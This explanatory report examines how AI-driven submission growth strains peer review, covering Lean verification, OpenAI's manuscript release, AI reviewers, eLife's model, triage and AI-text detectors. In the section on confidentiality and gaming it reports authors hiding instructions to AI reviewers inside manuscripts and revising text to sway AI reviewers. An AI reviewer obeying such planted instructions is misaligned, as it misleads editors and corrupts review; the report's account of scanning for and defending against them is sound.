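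Until recently, translating a proof into Lean took so long that few authors tried. In *Lean for the working mathematician*, Taylor (2026) says that AI now lets mathematicians verify their own papers, and gives instructions for anyone who subscribes to a leading model. Journals could therefore ask for Lean code with a submission. The reviewer would then read the statement and the definitions and decide whether the result is interesting, without checking every line of the proof.

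### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions to or progress on 372 mathematical problems. It had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). The next day it withdrew three manuscripts. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reported that one contained a sign error that invalidated an argument, and the other two relied on the same construction.

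According to Xena, about 45 percent of the manuscripts came with Lean code, but none of the three withdrawn ones did. Lean would have caught a sign error that breaks an argument. Still, three withdrawals in a day are weak evidence of how many errors remain in the manuscripts without code, because few experts can have read them closely by then.

Lean code also doesn't guarantee that a paper's main theorem has been formally checked. Xena, as quoted by theHigherGeometer, estimates that for about 38 of 290 theorems with code, the code does not even state the paper's main theorem. One manuscript offers a proof of Lech's conjecture, an algebra question open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean file is a corollary from later in the paper. OpenAI had never said that the code covered the main results, and Xena's impression is that the company published before some of the formal proofs were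 complete.

In August, OpenAI released solutions to ten major problems, all with a formal proof, according to its announcement, quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*. Two months later, the company released 722 manuscripts, fewer than half of which had any code. Even in mathematics, the field best suited to automatic checking, one of the best-equipped AI companies published proofs faster than it formalized them. That gap should be easier to close than a shortage of reviewers, because computers can do most of the remaining work.

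Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026), in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, support formalizing mathematics on a large scale but warn that a rushed effort would probably do "lasting damage". One plausible risk is that a badly chosen definition spreads through a whole library because later proofs reuse it. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI maths release*, reported that mathematicians advising OpenAI described the October release as "the beginning, not the completion". People still have to understand the proofs and decide which results are worth building on.

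### Why most sciences have no such checker

A mathematical proof can be entirely on the page, but most scientific papers describe things that happened somewhere else. In the invented study of nurses' blood sugar, a program could recalculate the averages, rerun the statistical test and compare the results with the text. It could not tell whether anyone took the blood samples, whether a nurse mislabelled half of them, or whether the night-shift nurses were already less healthy when the study began. The first two questions need access to the clinic and its records, and the third needs judgment about what else could explain the result.

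Automatic checking therefore works best for purely formal claims. Software is the closest field to mathematics, and Lean's own presentation describes an AI system that rewrote a widely used compression program in Lean and proved that decompressing a compressed file returns the original. In computational research, a journal can at least rerun the analysis if the researchers share their code and data, which would catch errors in the analysis but not invented data. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), which reviewed 230 publications and institutional records, concludes that validating evidence still takes substantial effort even as AI makes papers and reviews easy to generate.

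### Confidentiality, accountability and gaming

A reviewer who pastes an unpublished paper into a public chatbot may be giving it to a company that keeps it. Most publishers forbid this, according to Dase and colleagues. The confidentiality concern is much weaker when the conference or journal runs the system itself. AAAI's agreement with OpenAI prevented the company from storing the papers or reviews, and Dase and colleagues suggest that journals could run models on their own computers, though small journals may lack the money or staff. Venues still disagree about AI in reviewing. Wu notes that of two computer architecture conferences in 2026, ISCA banned it and ASPLOS allowed it if reviewers disclosed it.

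Accountability is harder to secure with a contract. An editor can ask a human reviewer to explain a harsh report, or stop inviting someone who writes careless ones, but a model bears no consequences for a bad review. AAAI dealt with this by leaving every decision to people. That works less well as AI saves more time, because the people who decide will have read less of the paper. Dase and colleagues describe a proposed rule that would help by requiring reviews written with AI to tie each substantive criticism to a specific section of the manuscript, so that an editor can check it quickly.

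Verma (2026), in *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?*, also objects that AI companies and their paid annotators shape the preferences that models apply when reviewing. In Verma's test, four of six OpenAI models accepted nearly all of 137 papers submitted to a selective conference. An editor can ignore that leniency if the AI only writes a report without scores, but not if it also recommends which papers to accept.

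Authors will also adapt to AI reviewers. Some have already hidden instructions to the AI in their manuscripts. Agents4Science scanned its submissions for such instructions, found attempts to manipulate the reviewers in two papers, and accepted neither. AAAI kept its exact prompts secret to guard against this kind of manipulation.

A subtler problem is that authors can consult an AI reviewer as often as they like. A journal gives an author one set of reviews per submission, but an author with a similar model can keep revising a paper until the model finds no more problems. Everyone benefits when the revisions fix real mistakes, as many did in the STOC pilot, but changes to the wording alone can earn better reviews even if the science is no better. Wang and colleagues cite controlled studies in which researchers shifted AI reviewers' judgments without improving the evidence. They conclude that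 tests on a fixed set of papers can overestimate how reliable an AI reviewer will be once authors adapt to it. There is much less research on what authors do after a conference introduces defenses.

Lean is far less vulnerable to this, because a proof it accepts is valid no matter how many versions the author tried. An author could still mislead readers, mainly by misdescribing the formal statement in the paper, so a human reviewer's time is best spent comparing the two.

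## The case for reviewing after publication and rewarding fewer papers

Authors keep revising a paper until a reviewer, human or AI, has no objections, because their jobs and grants depend on getting papers accepted. A cap on submissions makes them wait and an AI reviewer gives them an answer sooner, but neither removes the incentive to write so many papers. People who favor reviewing after publication want to change that incentive, arguing that authors will use any tool that produces more papers as long as hiring committees and funders count them.

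They also think journals waste experts' time. Posting a paper now costs almost nothing, and readers can still find the preprint after a journal rejects it. Yet the next journal's reviewers may assess the paper again, even if hardly anyone will read it. On this view, it is better to publish papers first and have experts review the ones that others rely on or that could hurt someone if they are wrong.

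In *Have we already hit the peer review breaking point?*, Hahnel, who founded the data repository Figshare, argues that the number of papers alone will make pre-publication review unsustainable. He heard at a conference that Elsevier, the largest academic publisher, received 3.5 million submissions in a year, 600,000 more than the year before. He calculates that if AI multiplies the world's papers by ten within five years, journals will need 200 to 300 million reviews a year. He doubts that all the researchers with doctorates could keep up, even if they did nothing else.

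His own numbers don't support that last claim. He counts about 20 million active researchers, so each would need to do 10 to 15 reviews a year, which at five hours each is 50 to 75 hours, or one to two weeks of work. Tenfold growth in five years would also require growth of about 58 percent a year. At the 17 percent he calculates for Elsevier, it would take almost 15 years, and at arXiv's recent 40 percent, just under seven. His conclusion is stronger if only a small share of those 20 million people ever review, and if authors respond to falling acceptance rates by trying more journals, as he expects. His remedy is to "publish then curate", posting papers first and letting experts pick out and assess the good ones later.

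### How eLife publishes and then reviews

The best-known journal working this way is eLife, a nonprofit that covers the life sciences. Its editors, who are active researchers, decide whether to send a submitted paper to reviewers. If they do, the paper must be available as a preprint, and the author pays $3,750 unless they can't afford it. Each reviewer writes a report for publication. The reviewers and editor also write a short assessment that uses a fixed vocabulary to rate the importance of the findings, from "useful" to "landmark", and the strength of the evidence, from "inadequate" to "exceptional".

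eLife then publishes the paper with the reports and the assessment, however harsh they are. The author can revise it, in which case the reviewers update their comments, or can declare it final at any point. Almost all authors do revise, according to eLife's *Scientific Publishing*, an editorial from March 2026.

Reviewing after publication saves reviewers' time mainly by removing the need to resubmit a paper in search of a friendlier journal. If a paper would otherwise get two five-hour reviews at each of two journals, reviewing it once takes 10 hours instead of 20. But eLife's editors still decline to review most submissions, and those papers presumably go elsewhere.

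Readers also get the reviews sooner. Rodgers and Pattinson, who work for eLife, give a median of 96 days in 2025 from submission to the first reviewed version. They compare this with an average of 250 days between a biology or medical preprint and its journal article. This comparison overstates eLife's advantage, because journal articles have usually been revised and a few very slow papers raise an average. Still, the Royal Society's medians from submission to publication are also well above eLife's.

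### What losing the impact factor did

eLife adopted this model in 2023. At the end of 2024, it learned that it would lose its impact factor, which is roughly the average number of citations that a journal's recent papers receive in a year. Clarivate, the company that calculates it, had decided not to give one to journals that publish papers their reviewers don't endorse, according to The Publication Plan's *eLife’s peer review approach leads to loss of impact factor* (2025). Timothy Behrens, eLife's editor-in-chief, says in FQxI's *Rethinking Gatekeeping in Science* that the journal offered Clarivate ways to keep indexing it and that Clarivate refused. eLife settled for a partial listing in one of Clarivate's indexes.

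Public reviews did not drive authors away from eLife in the first two years of its new model, but losing the impact factor did. By Rodgers and Pattinson's figures, eLife received about 510 submissions a month in the model's first eleven months and about 530 a month in 2024. In 2025, after it lost its impact factor, submissions fell by 55 percent to about 240 a month, and the number of papers sent to reviewers fell by 41 percent, from 1,719 to 1,013.

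Submissions fell by 18 percent from the UK, 40 percent from the United States, 52 percent from Germany, 75 percent from Italy and 80 percent from China. eLife was still on the Chinese Academy of Sciences' list of top journals, but that apparently didn't make up for the missing impact factor.

eLife's editors conclude that the model works. Submissions were fairly stable through 2025, and reviewers' ratings of the published papers were distributed much as they had been before the change. That is reassuring, but reviewers may judge a paper against what they are used to seeing in eLife, and it is the journal's own staff who report the comparison. Money matters too. eLife's *Annual Report* gives a 21 percent fall in revenue for 2025, and grants supplied 55 percent of what remained. A journal that lived on fees alone would have had a much harder year.

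Governments may supply that kind of support. The European Commission and funders from 11 countries are expanding Open Research Europe, a free platform with a similar model, according to Goodlede's *Preprint-centric publishing model gets major boost*, which summarizes a report in *Nature*. The platform's budget is €16 million through 2030, or about €4 million a year. eLife spends roughly that annual amount to publish a thousand papers, while Open Research Europe is open to 2.5 million researchers.

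One objection is that review before publication also deters authors from submitting weak papers. *Will anyone review this paper?* (2025) points out that authors who expect a strict review screen their own work and don't send everything to the most prestigious journals. Authors who can publish regardless have less reason to hold back. eLife's submissions held steady in 2023 and 2024, which is some evidence against this, but its authors still had to get past an editor and knew that a bad report would appear beside their paper. A server that publishes everything and reviews only some of it has neither deterrent.

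### Triage

Triage means deciding quickly which papers deserve a full review. Journals already do it through desk rejection. Leading journals commonly desk-reject 40 to 80 percent of submissions, according to Bakker and Kasper in *Stop Formatting Before the Desk Reject*. They propose submitting in stages so that authors don't format a paper for a journal that will reject it within days. Twenty journal editors who met in April 2026 recommended desk-rejecting more papers to protect reviewers, according to a report by Neyazi and Lawrence.

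Nobody can easily tell whether editors are rejecting these papers for the right reasons. *Peer Review Triage* (Heckner Swain, 2026) describes a system in which authors control the volume of papers, editors control the speed, and editors and reviewers together control the quality. Heckner Swain, a vice president at the publishing technology company Silverchair, reports that editors desk-rejected about 2.5 papers for each one they accepted in 2025, up from 1.7 in 2022. She writes that either editors are raising their standards or the backlog of papers is pushing them into faster decisions. When volume, speed and quality all change at once, a journal may not know which explanation is right.

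A third possibility is that standards stayed the same and submissions got worse. eLife's figures are similarly ambiguous. Its editors sent 27 percent of submissions to reviewers in 2024 and 35 percent in 2025, which Rodgers and Pattinson take as a sign that weak submissions declined fastest. But editors with half as many papers to sort could also have become more generous. One way to find out is to track desk-rejected papers. If a growing share later appear in journals of the same standing, editors are probably rejecting for lack of capacity.

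Editors can also err by sending too many papers to reviewers. Künzli, von dem Knesebeck and colleagues, writing about public health journals, warn that when reviewers reject these papers, their authors submit them to another journal, where they use up more reviews.

Kostakos (2026) proposes in *Ignore the Writing* that authors submit a 1,500-word brief and an appendix, of any length, that software can verify. Reviewers would read the brief, which takes under ten minutes, to judge whether the work was worth doing, and AI models would check the experimental record in the appendix. The appendix is the weak point, because most sciences have nothing like Lean to check it with.

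Supporters of reviewing after publication usually want triage by consequence, in which papers with more at stake get more scrutiny. This differs from desk rejection because the papers are already public. Suppose one preprint reports that a common blood pressure drug is safe at twice the usual dose, and another describes a slightly faster way to sort photographs. Ordinary review would give each ten hours of experts' time. Under triage, a statistician and a heart specialist might spend 18 hours on the first, including checking the patient data, while an editor looks briefly at the second and waits to see if anyone uses it.

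An editor can spot possible harm from a paper's subject on the day it is published. Use takes longer to measure, and by the time a paper has a hundred citations, other researchers have already built on it. Reviewers who prioritize papers by use therefore catch errors late, but in the papers where correction matters most.

### The four scenarios in "Peer Review 2027"

*Peer Review 2027*, a January 2026 paper by Munger and other editors of social science journals, describes four ways publishing could settle down. In the first, everyone uses AI without limits; in the second, nobody may use it; in the third, only editors and reviewers may; and in the fourth, authors use it freely while people put more effort into evaluating the results. The editors ask whether each outcome is desirable and whether it is stable, meaning that nobody would gain by breaking the rules.

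According to Munger, banning authors from using AI fails the second test because each author gains by using it secretly and editors can rarely prove it. The rule against plagiarism holds because a copied passage is decisive evidence, and most uses of AI leave no comparable evidence. The group therefore prefers the fourth scenario, with different rules for authors and reviewers. Journals could use AI for defined tasks such as rerunning an analysis, but people should still make the judgments, and universities should give that work more money and prestige.

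Munger's plan differs greatly from Hahnel's position because it keeps review before publication and asks for more human hours. It also depends on a double standard, in which authors may use AI but reviewers may not. Neyazi and Lawrence report that some of the editors who met in April doubted journals can maintain it. The same editors noted that promotion committees hardly notice reviewing. Munger's plan will make little progress unless those committees change what they reward.

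### Hiring and funding on a few chosen works

The usual proposal is for each candidate to name a few works, perhaps five, and for the committee to ignore the rest. This weakens the incentive to produce in bulk without removing it. Under the assumptions of Lawford's model of quotas, someone who writes ten papers and submits the best five gets an average score of 0.73, and someone who writes twenty and submits the best five gets 0.86. Doubling output raises the score by 18 percent, whereas it would double the score if the committee counted papers.

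Hiring committees count papers because counting takes little time. If 200 people apply for a post and each names five works, spending an hour on each work takes 1,000 hours. Reading only the works of ten finalists takes 50 hours, but then the committee has to choose the finalists some other way, probably from their publication lists. Public assessments like eLife's could help because their reviewers have already read the papers.

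In *Detection tools won’t save the scholarly record from the AI paper avalanche*, Al-Hashimi, who runs research at King's College London, wants universities to go further and drop fixed publication targets for doctoral students. He also wants funders to rely more on narrative CVs, in which applicants describe their contributions in prose instead of listing papers. He thinks universities should judge their own staff by the quality of selected work, as Britain does in its Research Excellence Framework, a national assessment that helps decide how much public money each university receives.

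Many institutions have already promised to change. Signatories of the Declaration on Research Assessment (DORA) pledge not to judge researchers by journal metrics. After eLife lost its impact factor, it asked universities and funders whether they still considered its papers. More than 100, over 95 percent of those that replied, said yes, but eLife's submissions fell by more than half in the same year. The institutions that replied may have been the sympathetic ones, and Rodgers and Pattinson acknowledge a gap between what universities sign and what departments do. Cook and Reuter, who edit a biology journal, also see a persisting "publish or perish" culture at institutions that have "at least nominally" accepted DORA (*Peer Review Week at JEB*, 2026).

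Britain's small drop in submissions fits the idea that assessment rules change behavior, but it is weak evidence. eLife has British roots and British funders, and submissions from France and India, which don't take part in the British assessment, fell only slightly more. The figures also measure attachment to the impact factor, not to the number of papers. A department can stop caring where people publish and still count how many papers they produce, so even full compliance with DORA might not reduce that number.

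A university that reforms alone also puts its doctoral students at a disadvantage, because most of them will apply for jobs elsewhere. A large funder is better placed to start, since it can apply one rule to applicants from many universities.

### Which papers would get a review

eLife sent 1,013 papers to reviewers in 2025, while arXiv received more than 1,300 a day in September 2026. The two serve mostly different fields, but the difference in scale suggests that most preprints would get no public review unless many more organizations provided one. Rodgers and Pattinson write that about 80 percent of preprints on the two main biology and medicine servers end up in journals. Journals therefore already arrange most of the expert reading that these papers get, and if they stopped, somebody else would have to invite the reviewers.

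Readers sometimes volunteer reviews, a practice that Patel and Chan (2026) call informal peer review in *You can just review things*. The blog post *Drinking from the firehose?* (2025), which urges academics to write more and publish less, went through a more organized process. Its first version received open reviews through MetaROR, a service for research about research, and a revised version followed with a reply to the reviewers. That worked because MetaROR found reviewers for a single post.

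Without an editor to assign papers, volunteers pick their own, and the quickest way to choose among a thousand papers is to look for familiar names. Well-known authors would then probably get most of the scrutiny and credit, while newcomers' papers went unread. Journals can hide authors' names from reviewers, but that does little good once a preprint with the names on it is online. A reviewing service could reduce the bias by choosing some of its papers at random.

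### How doctors and reporters would know what to trust

Publication in a peer-reviewed journal is a weaker sign that a result is sound than journalists, who often rely on it, may think. *Putting Journal-based Peer Review in Its Place* argues that journals rarely prioritize checking accuracy and usually don't require authors to report enough for anyone to check it.

eLife's two ratings tell a reader more than a journal's acceptance does, provided the reader looks at both. A paper can be "landmark" in importance and "inadequate" in evidence, and a headline is likely to pick up the first word. eLife's own annual report calls a paper on whether the extinct species *Homo naledi* buried its dead "potentially landmark" without mentioning how strong the evidence is.

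Papers that nobody has reviewed are harder to deal with, because a missing assessment doesn't help readers tell a sound study from a fabricated one. Databases would have to do the sorting that journals used to do. They have already started, with Clarivate listing only part of what eLife publishes and eLife warning authors that each database applies its own criteria. A panel writing treatment guidelines has time to appraise a study for itself, but a doctor between appointments doesn't. There is a good case for keeping review before publication for papers that could change how doctors treat patients, such as the one on doubling a drug dose, and using the hours saved on other papers to do it quickly.

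## Has research output outgrown its reviewers, and is AI the cause?

Submission caps, AI reviewers and reviewing after publication all respond to the same complaint, that there are too many papers for the people who check them. Submissions have jumped since 2024, and AI is probably the main reason. Editors must also invite about twice as many people for each review as in 2018, though reviewers began declining more often long before chatbots existed. There is much less evidence that reviews have become slower or shallower, partly because editors have rejected more papers themselves and recruited more people.

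### How fast submissions are growing

Elsevier says it received 3.5 million submissions in 2024 and more than 4.2 million in 2025, figures Achim (2026) cites in *The Verification Bottleneck*. Hahnel's figures imply about 2.9 million in 2023, so the total rose by roughly 45 percent in two years. Springer Nature, the second-largest publisher, received 3.1 million in 2025, up more than 30 percent, according to its press release *Springer Nature's 2025 Annual Report shows increased impact and value* (2026).

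This growth is far above the usual pace. Frank Vrancken Peeters, Springer Nature's chief executive, told investors in the company's *Financial Results FY 2025 Conference Call* (2026) that publishers used to expect growth of 3.5 to 4 percent a year. Achim cites an estimate of 4 to 6 percent for much of the twentieth century. At 5 percent, Elsevier would have gained 175,000 submissions in 2025, but it gained about 700,000.

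Publishers have a commercial interest in these numbers. More than half of Springer Nature's articles are open access, a model in which publishers usually earn money for each article they publish, and Vrancken Peeters cited strong submission growth as a reason to expect a good 2026. He also said the company was taking market share, so some of its extra papers would otherwise have gone to rivals. Adding the publishers' totals together would overcount papers, because a manuscript that Elsevier rejects and Springer Nature then receives appears in both.

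Josh Dahl, who runs ScholarOne, a system that journals use to handle submissions, reported that its journals received 33 percent more submissions in the first quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. Submissions rose 81 percent at journals that had received fewer than 15 papers a quarter in 2025, and 20 percent at those that had received more than 1,500. Silverchair, which sells ScholarOne, benefits if editors feel they need better software, though it also warns that talk of a crisis in peer review suits publishers, vendors and funders.

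The 81 percent increase amounts to few papers per journal. A journal that used to get 10 a quarter now gets 18, while one that used to get 2,000 now gets 2,400. The figure also probably overstates the trend, because some journals were in the smallest group only after an unusually quiet year and would have recovered anyway. But small journals often rely on part-time editors and volunteers, as Dahl points out, and eight more papers can be a lot of work for them.

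One fast quarter is also a weak basis for a forecast. Hansen (2026) reports in *The Pressure Point* that ScholarOne's 2025 total was 3.86 million submissions, only 7 percent more than in 2024, whereas Dahl reports 17 percent growth for 2025. The most likely explanation is that Dahl's figure covers only the first quarter. If so, submissions grew by about 4 percent in the rest of that year, before the jump to 33 percent.

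Computer science conferences have grown even faster. AAAI received nearly 29,000 papers for its 2026 meeting, but its committee grew faster than its submissions, so the number of papers per member fell by almost a third. Many of the members were presumably new to reviewing for AAAI, though.

### How many invitations a review takes

People accepted 43 percent of the review invitations that journals sent through ScholarOne in 2018 and 22 percent in 2024, according to NISO's *New Report Highlights Trends and Challenges in Peer Review* (2026), which summarizes Silverchair's latest annual report. At those rates, editors had to send about 2,330 invitations to get 1,000 acceptances in 2018 and about 4,550 in 2024. Getting 1,000 reviews took more invitations, because some people accept and never send a report.

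The extra 2,220 invitations take time as well as effort. Silverchair calculates that for every 100 invitations, editors wait a combined 407 days for people who say no or don't answer. That is about 18 days for each review they secure. A paper isn't necessarily delayed by all 18 days, since an editor can invite several people at once.

The share of review invitations that researchers accept can fall even if they review as much as before. A researcher who agrees to four reviews a year accepts 44 percent of her invitations if editors send her nine, and 22 percent if they send her 18. Part of the fall may be due to editors sending more invitations.

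ScholarOne's figures show that review invitations more than doubled while the share accepted roughly halved, so the number of accepted invitations rose by at least about 2 percent. Over about the same period, the pool of reviewers grew by 54 percent, so the average reviewer agreed to fewer reviews unless invitations roughly tripled.

The number of papers almost certainly grew faster than the number of reviews, and editors made up some of the difference by rejecting more papers without review. Dahl reports that between 2022 and 2025, decisions on submissions rose by 43 percent and desk rejections by 72 percent. His ratios of desk rejections to acceptances imply that acceptances rose by only about 17 percent.

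AI did not start this trend. At six ecology and evolution journals, the share of invitations that led to a finished review fell from about 56 percent in 2003 to 37 percent in 2015, according to a study that Achim cites. In ScholarOne's data, invitations started getting harder to fill in 2020, two years before ChatGPT, and have become harder to fill every year since, according to Silverchair's *The Future of Peer Review Report* (2025).

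### What happened at one journal

Editors of *Organization Science*, a leading management journal, have published the most detailed study of AI's effect on a journal. *More Versus Better* (Gartenberg, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) examined 6,957 first submissions and 10,389 reviews from January 2021 to February 2026. It scored every abstract and review with Pangram, a program that estimates how much of a text was written by AI, and sorted the scores into four bands, from below 15 percent (little or no AI writing) to above 70 percent.

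Submissions were 42 percent higher in the 23 months ending in November 2025 than in the 23 months ending in November 2023. ChatGPT came out in November 2022 and was available for half of the earlier period, so the 42 percent probably understates the growth since its release. Submissions fell in the lowest of the four bands, and the other three accounted for the whole increase. By February 2026, most submissions showed some AI writing.

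Gartenberg and colleagues conclude that AI is the main cause, rather than growth in the field or in the journal's reputation. Their evidence suggests this but can't quite establish it. A hypothetical journal used to get 100 papers, all written without AI. It now gets 142, of which 60 are written without AI and 82 show signs of it. Forty of those 82 probably come from authors who would have submitted anyway. The other 42 may exist only because AI made them easy to write, or they may come from new business schools, whose staff use AI to write because nearly everyone does.

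Gartenberg and colleagues came closer to identifying a cause by comparing business schools. In 2005 the University of Texas at Dallas began ranking these schools by how much they published in a short list of journals. Some schools then published much more in those journals, which suggests that they reward staff for it. The researchers matched 48 of these schools with 48 that had similar records before 2005 but responded less to the ranking. After ChatGPT appeared, submissions from the first group grew by about one paper per school per year more than those from the second, and all of the difference was in the bands with more AI writing.

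One would expect this if AI adds papers mainly where employers count them. But the effect shrinks by a third and becomes statistically weaker when schools in mainland China and Hong Kong are excluded, and the researchers call their measure of incentives noisy.

Editors judged the AI-written papers more harshly, probably without knowing that AI had been used. They desk-rejected 44 percent of papers in the lowest band of AI use and 70 percent in the highest, and invited revisions of 12 percent and 3 percent respectively. But when the researchers compared papers by the same author, AI writing no longer made a significant difference. The gap may therefore come more from differences between authors than from the effect of AI on a given paper.

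Reviewers at *Organization Science* saw few of these papers. Since ChatGPT's release, papers in the highest band have made up 10 percent of submissions but only 6 percent of those that editors sent to reviewers. Most of the extra work fell on the editors, while the number of papers per reviewer stayed about the same. The journal went from six deputy editors to eleven and from about 30 active senior editors to about 60, and some deputy editors now handle more than 250 papers a year.

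The analysis covers one journal in one field, and other journals may not be able to double their number of editors. Researchers outside the journal would also need to repeat the analysis before anyone relied on it heavily, because all four authors edit the journal and Pangram gave them free use of its program.

### What happened to authors who adopted AI

In *Scientific production in the era of large language models* (2025), Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues compared researchers who had started using AI with those who had not, based on preprints on arXiv, bioRxiv (for biology) and SSRN (mostly for social science) up to June 2024. AI users posted 36 percent more preprints, according to the summary by Gartenberg and colleagues. Achim gives a range of 24 to 89 percent, depending on the field and the researcher.

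These effects are large enough to matter for journals. If half of researchers adopted AI and each wrote 36 percent more, output would rise by 18 percent. If all did, it would rise by 36 percent, still less than Elsevier's 45 percent rise in two years. But the study ended in mid-2024, and AI has become much better at research since then, so the effect is probably larger now.

The estimate may also be too high. Researchers don't announce when they start using a chatbot, so anyone studying the question has to infer it from their writing. People who write more have more chances to reveal AI use, which can make adopters look more productive even if AI didn't help them. An author may also turn to AI because she already has several papers to finish. Comparing each author's output before and after adoption removes fixed differences between people, but it can't rule out other changes at the same time,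 such as a new grant or an approaching tenure decision.

Kusumegi and colleagues also found that polished writing is no longer a sign of quality. More sophisticated prose was associated with a better chance of later publication for papers people wrote themselves but, according to Achim, a worse chance for papers written with AI.

The *Organization Science* study supports this. The abstracts it examined became much harder to read after 2022, as measured by a standard formula that penalizes long words and sentences, and those with the most AI writing scored worst. The formula is a crude measure of quality, as several early readers told Gartenberg and colleagues. AI-written abstracts also hedged less, used fewer passive sentences and were more specific. But long words and intricate sentences, which may once have suggested that an author had worked hard, no longer do.

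This matters for reviewing capacity because editors use quick impressions to decide which papers deserve a reviewer's time. Achim modeled what happens when those impressions become unreliable. In the model, researchers know how good their own work is, but the editor sees only its scope, meaning how ambitious and extensive it looks. Broad papers used to take a lot of work, so weaker researchers couldn't easily imitate stronger ones. As AI reduces that work, the editor has to demand even broader papers to tell stronger researchers from weaker ones, and those papers take longer to check.

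Eventually the editor no longer has the resources to separate strong papers from weak ones and spends more reviewing time on the weak ones. Reviewers in the model volunteer because they want to help establish good science, so they do less as the average paper gets worse. If editors could see quality directly, making research easier to produce would never reduce reviewing and could increase it. The model doesn't show that this is already happening, and acceptance rates began falling too early for it to fully explain the decline. But it does give reason to expect that better screening would bring some reviewers back.

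### How far to trust AI-text detectors

Much of the evidence that AI caused the surge depends on programs that guess whether AI wrote a text. Older detectors had a poor reputation, partly because some research found that they more often wrongly flagged text by people writing in a second language. Newer ones are better. Gartenberg and colleagues cite a 2025 test by the economists Jabarian and Imas, in which Pangram wrongly flagged fewer than 1 in 1,000 human texts and missed between 0.5 and 4 percent of AI-written ones.

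Submissions to *Organization Science* from before ChatGPT's release provide a check on false alarms, because nobody could have used it to write them. Pangram gave nearly all submissions from 2021 and 2022 a low score, whether or not their authors worked in English-speaking countries. That is good evidence that Pangram doesn't mistake ordinary academic prose for AI writing. It can't rule out false alarms in newer papers, since people who read a lot of AI text may start to write like it.

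An AI detector's error rate that is harmless in a study can be serious when an editor acts on it. Pangram's maker reports that the tool classifies 99.84 percent of human texts correctly. At that rate, if Elsevier ran it on 4.2 million submissions written entirely by people, it would flag about 6,700 as AI-written. Gartenberg and colleagues therefore publish only totals and advise editors not to reject papers automatically based on a score.

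Detectors are more likely to miss AI use than to report it where there was none. Pangram's developers trained it to avoid false alarms even if it missed more AI writing. It also can't detect AI use in the research itself, such as in coding or data analysis. Gartenberg and colleagues, for example, used AI to write code, outline sections and find better phrasing for their article, then revised heavily, and Pangram scored the result at 8.8 percent, well within the lowest band. Abstracts are a fair guide to whole papers on average, but some papers with a human-looking abstract had a good deal of AI writing in the body.

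The tests that Gartenberg and colleagues cite also used AI systems from 2024 and 2025, and detectors have to keep up with newer ones. Detectors are good enough to show that AI writing has spread quickly, though they probably understate how far. They can't show whether a paper would exist without AI.

### Other explanations for the surge

Some of the increase continues a trend that began before 2022. Silverchair reports that the number of articles on ScholarOne rose 39 percent in medicine and 63 percent in the social sciences in the five years to 2024, or about 7 and 10 percent a year. Submissions to *Organization Science* were also climbing before ChatGPT. But a steady trend would not explain why growth at the largest publishers has reached 20 or 30 percent a year.

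There are also more researchers. Vrancken Peeters attributed the rapid growth in submissions to AI and the spread of research to more countries, including China, India and Turkey. Researchers at Chinese institutions wrote just over 30 percent of ScholarOne's articles in 2024. More researchers can explain a long rise in submissions, but their number doesn't grow by a fifth in a year. New researchers can also review, and Silverchair found that reviewing grew by 63 to 93 percent across South, Southeast and East Asia between 2018 and 2024.

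Publishers encourage submissions too. Springer Nature launched 50 journals in 2025, and authors clicked through from its tool for finding a suitable journal to submit a paper more than half a million times. When one of its journals rejects a paper as out of scope, another tool recommends a second Springer Nature journal. The company says these recommendations rose by more than 40 percent in 2025 and added more than a percentage point to the growth in its published articles. If it counts a transferred paper as a new submission, some manuscripts appear twice in its submission total.

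Repeated submission of the same papers could account for a substantial part of the growth in submissions. If every journal accepts 25 percent of papers and authors resubmit until one accepts, each paper goes to four journals on average. If journals cut their acceptance rate to 20 percent, each paper goes to five, and total submissions rise by 25 percent with no increase in the number of papers written. Springer Nature's submissions grew by more than 30 percent in 2025, while its published articles grew by about 12 percent. This suggests that its journals are rejecting a larger share, though many of the papers submitted late in the year were still under review.

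Nobody knows how common this is across publishing. Gartenberg and colleagues searched for the papers that *Organization Science* had rejected and could not find most of them, probably because many were still under review at other journals. Publishers could find out by comparing titles and abstracts across their submission systems.

Something else has to trigger a rise in resubmissions, however, because journals reject a larger share of papers mainly when they receive more or worse ones. Resubmission therefore probably magnifies the effect of AI. AI also makes it easier to reformat a rejected paper for the next journal, and helps researchers in new countries write in English. These causes overlap so much that it may be impossible to divide the growth neatly between them.

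The best case that AI is the main cause of the recent acceleration is that submissions sped up after good writing tools became widely available, authors who adopted them posted more papers, and the growth at *Organization Science* came entirely from papers with AI writing. This evidence isn't decisive. Wang and colleagues warn that making papers easier to produce doesn't by itself prove that AI caused more submissions, and Dahl says that ScholarOne's data can't separate AI's effect from ordinary growth. But the other explanations mostly describe slow changes, and the recent change was fast.

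### Signs that reviewers are overloaded

A journal can receive many more papers without overloading its reviewers, as *Organization Science* did. The most direct evidence of overload would be a count of papers that editors rejected because they couldn't find anyone to review them. Neither Silverchair nor the two big publishers report one, though editors could easily record the reason for each rejection in the submission system.

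Desk rejections are a poor substitute, because their causes are hard to separate. At *Organization Science*, the high rejection rate for papers with a lot of AI writing suggests that editors were mostly turning away weak work. A better test would be whether papers with little AI writing are desk-rejected more often now than similar papers were in 2021. If they are, good papers are probably losing their chance of a review because of the number of other submissions.

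Longer delays would be another sign that output has outgrown reviewers, but so far delays have been getting shorter. According to Silverchair, the time from submission to acceptance on ScholarOne fell more in 2024 than in any other year since 2018, and over the whole period it fell by 6 to 19 days in the five fields with the biggest changes. In the survey that NISO summarizes, 19 percent of authors complained about how long decisions take, and 60 percent about having to log in to several submission systems.

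These figures don't rule out a problem. They cover only accepted papers, so they leave out any that waited months for a reviewer before the editor gave up. Publishers may also have sped up the steps that their own staff and software handle, which would hide slower reviewing. The figures also end in 2024, before the largest increases.

Shallower reports would be the most worrying sign, and there is a little evidence of them. More than 30 percent of recent reviews at *Organization Science* showed some AI writing. Gartenberg and colleagues compared reviews of the same paper, allowing for each reviewer's habits, and counted words related to different topics. Reviews with more AI writing used more words about theory and fewer about data, and they were about as long as the others. The shifts were modest, roughly a quarter of the normal variation between reviews, but checking the data is one of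 a reviewer's main jobs.

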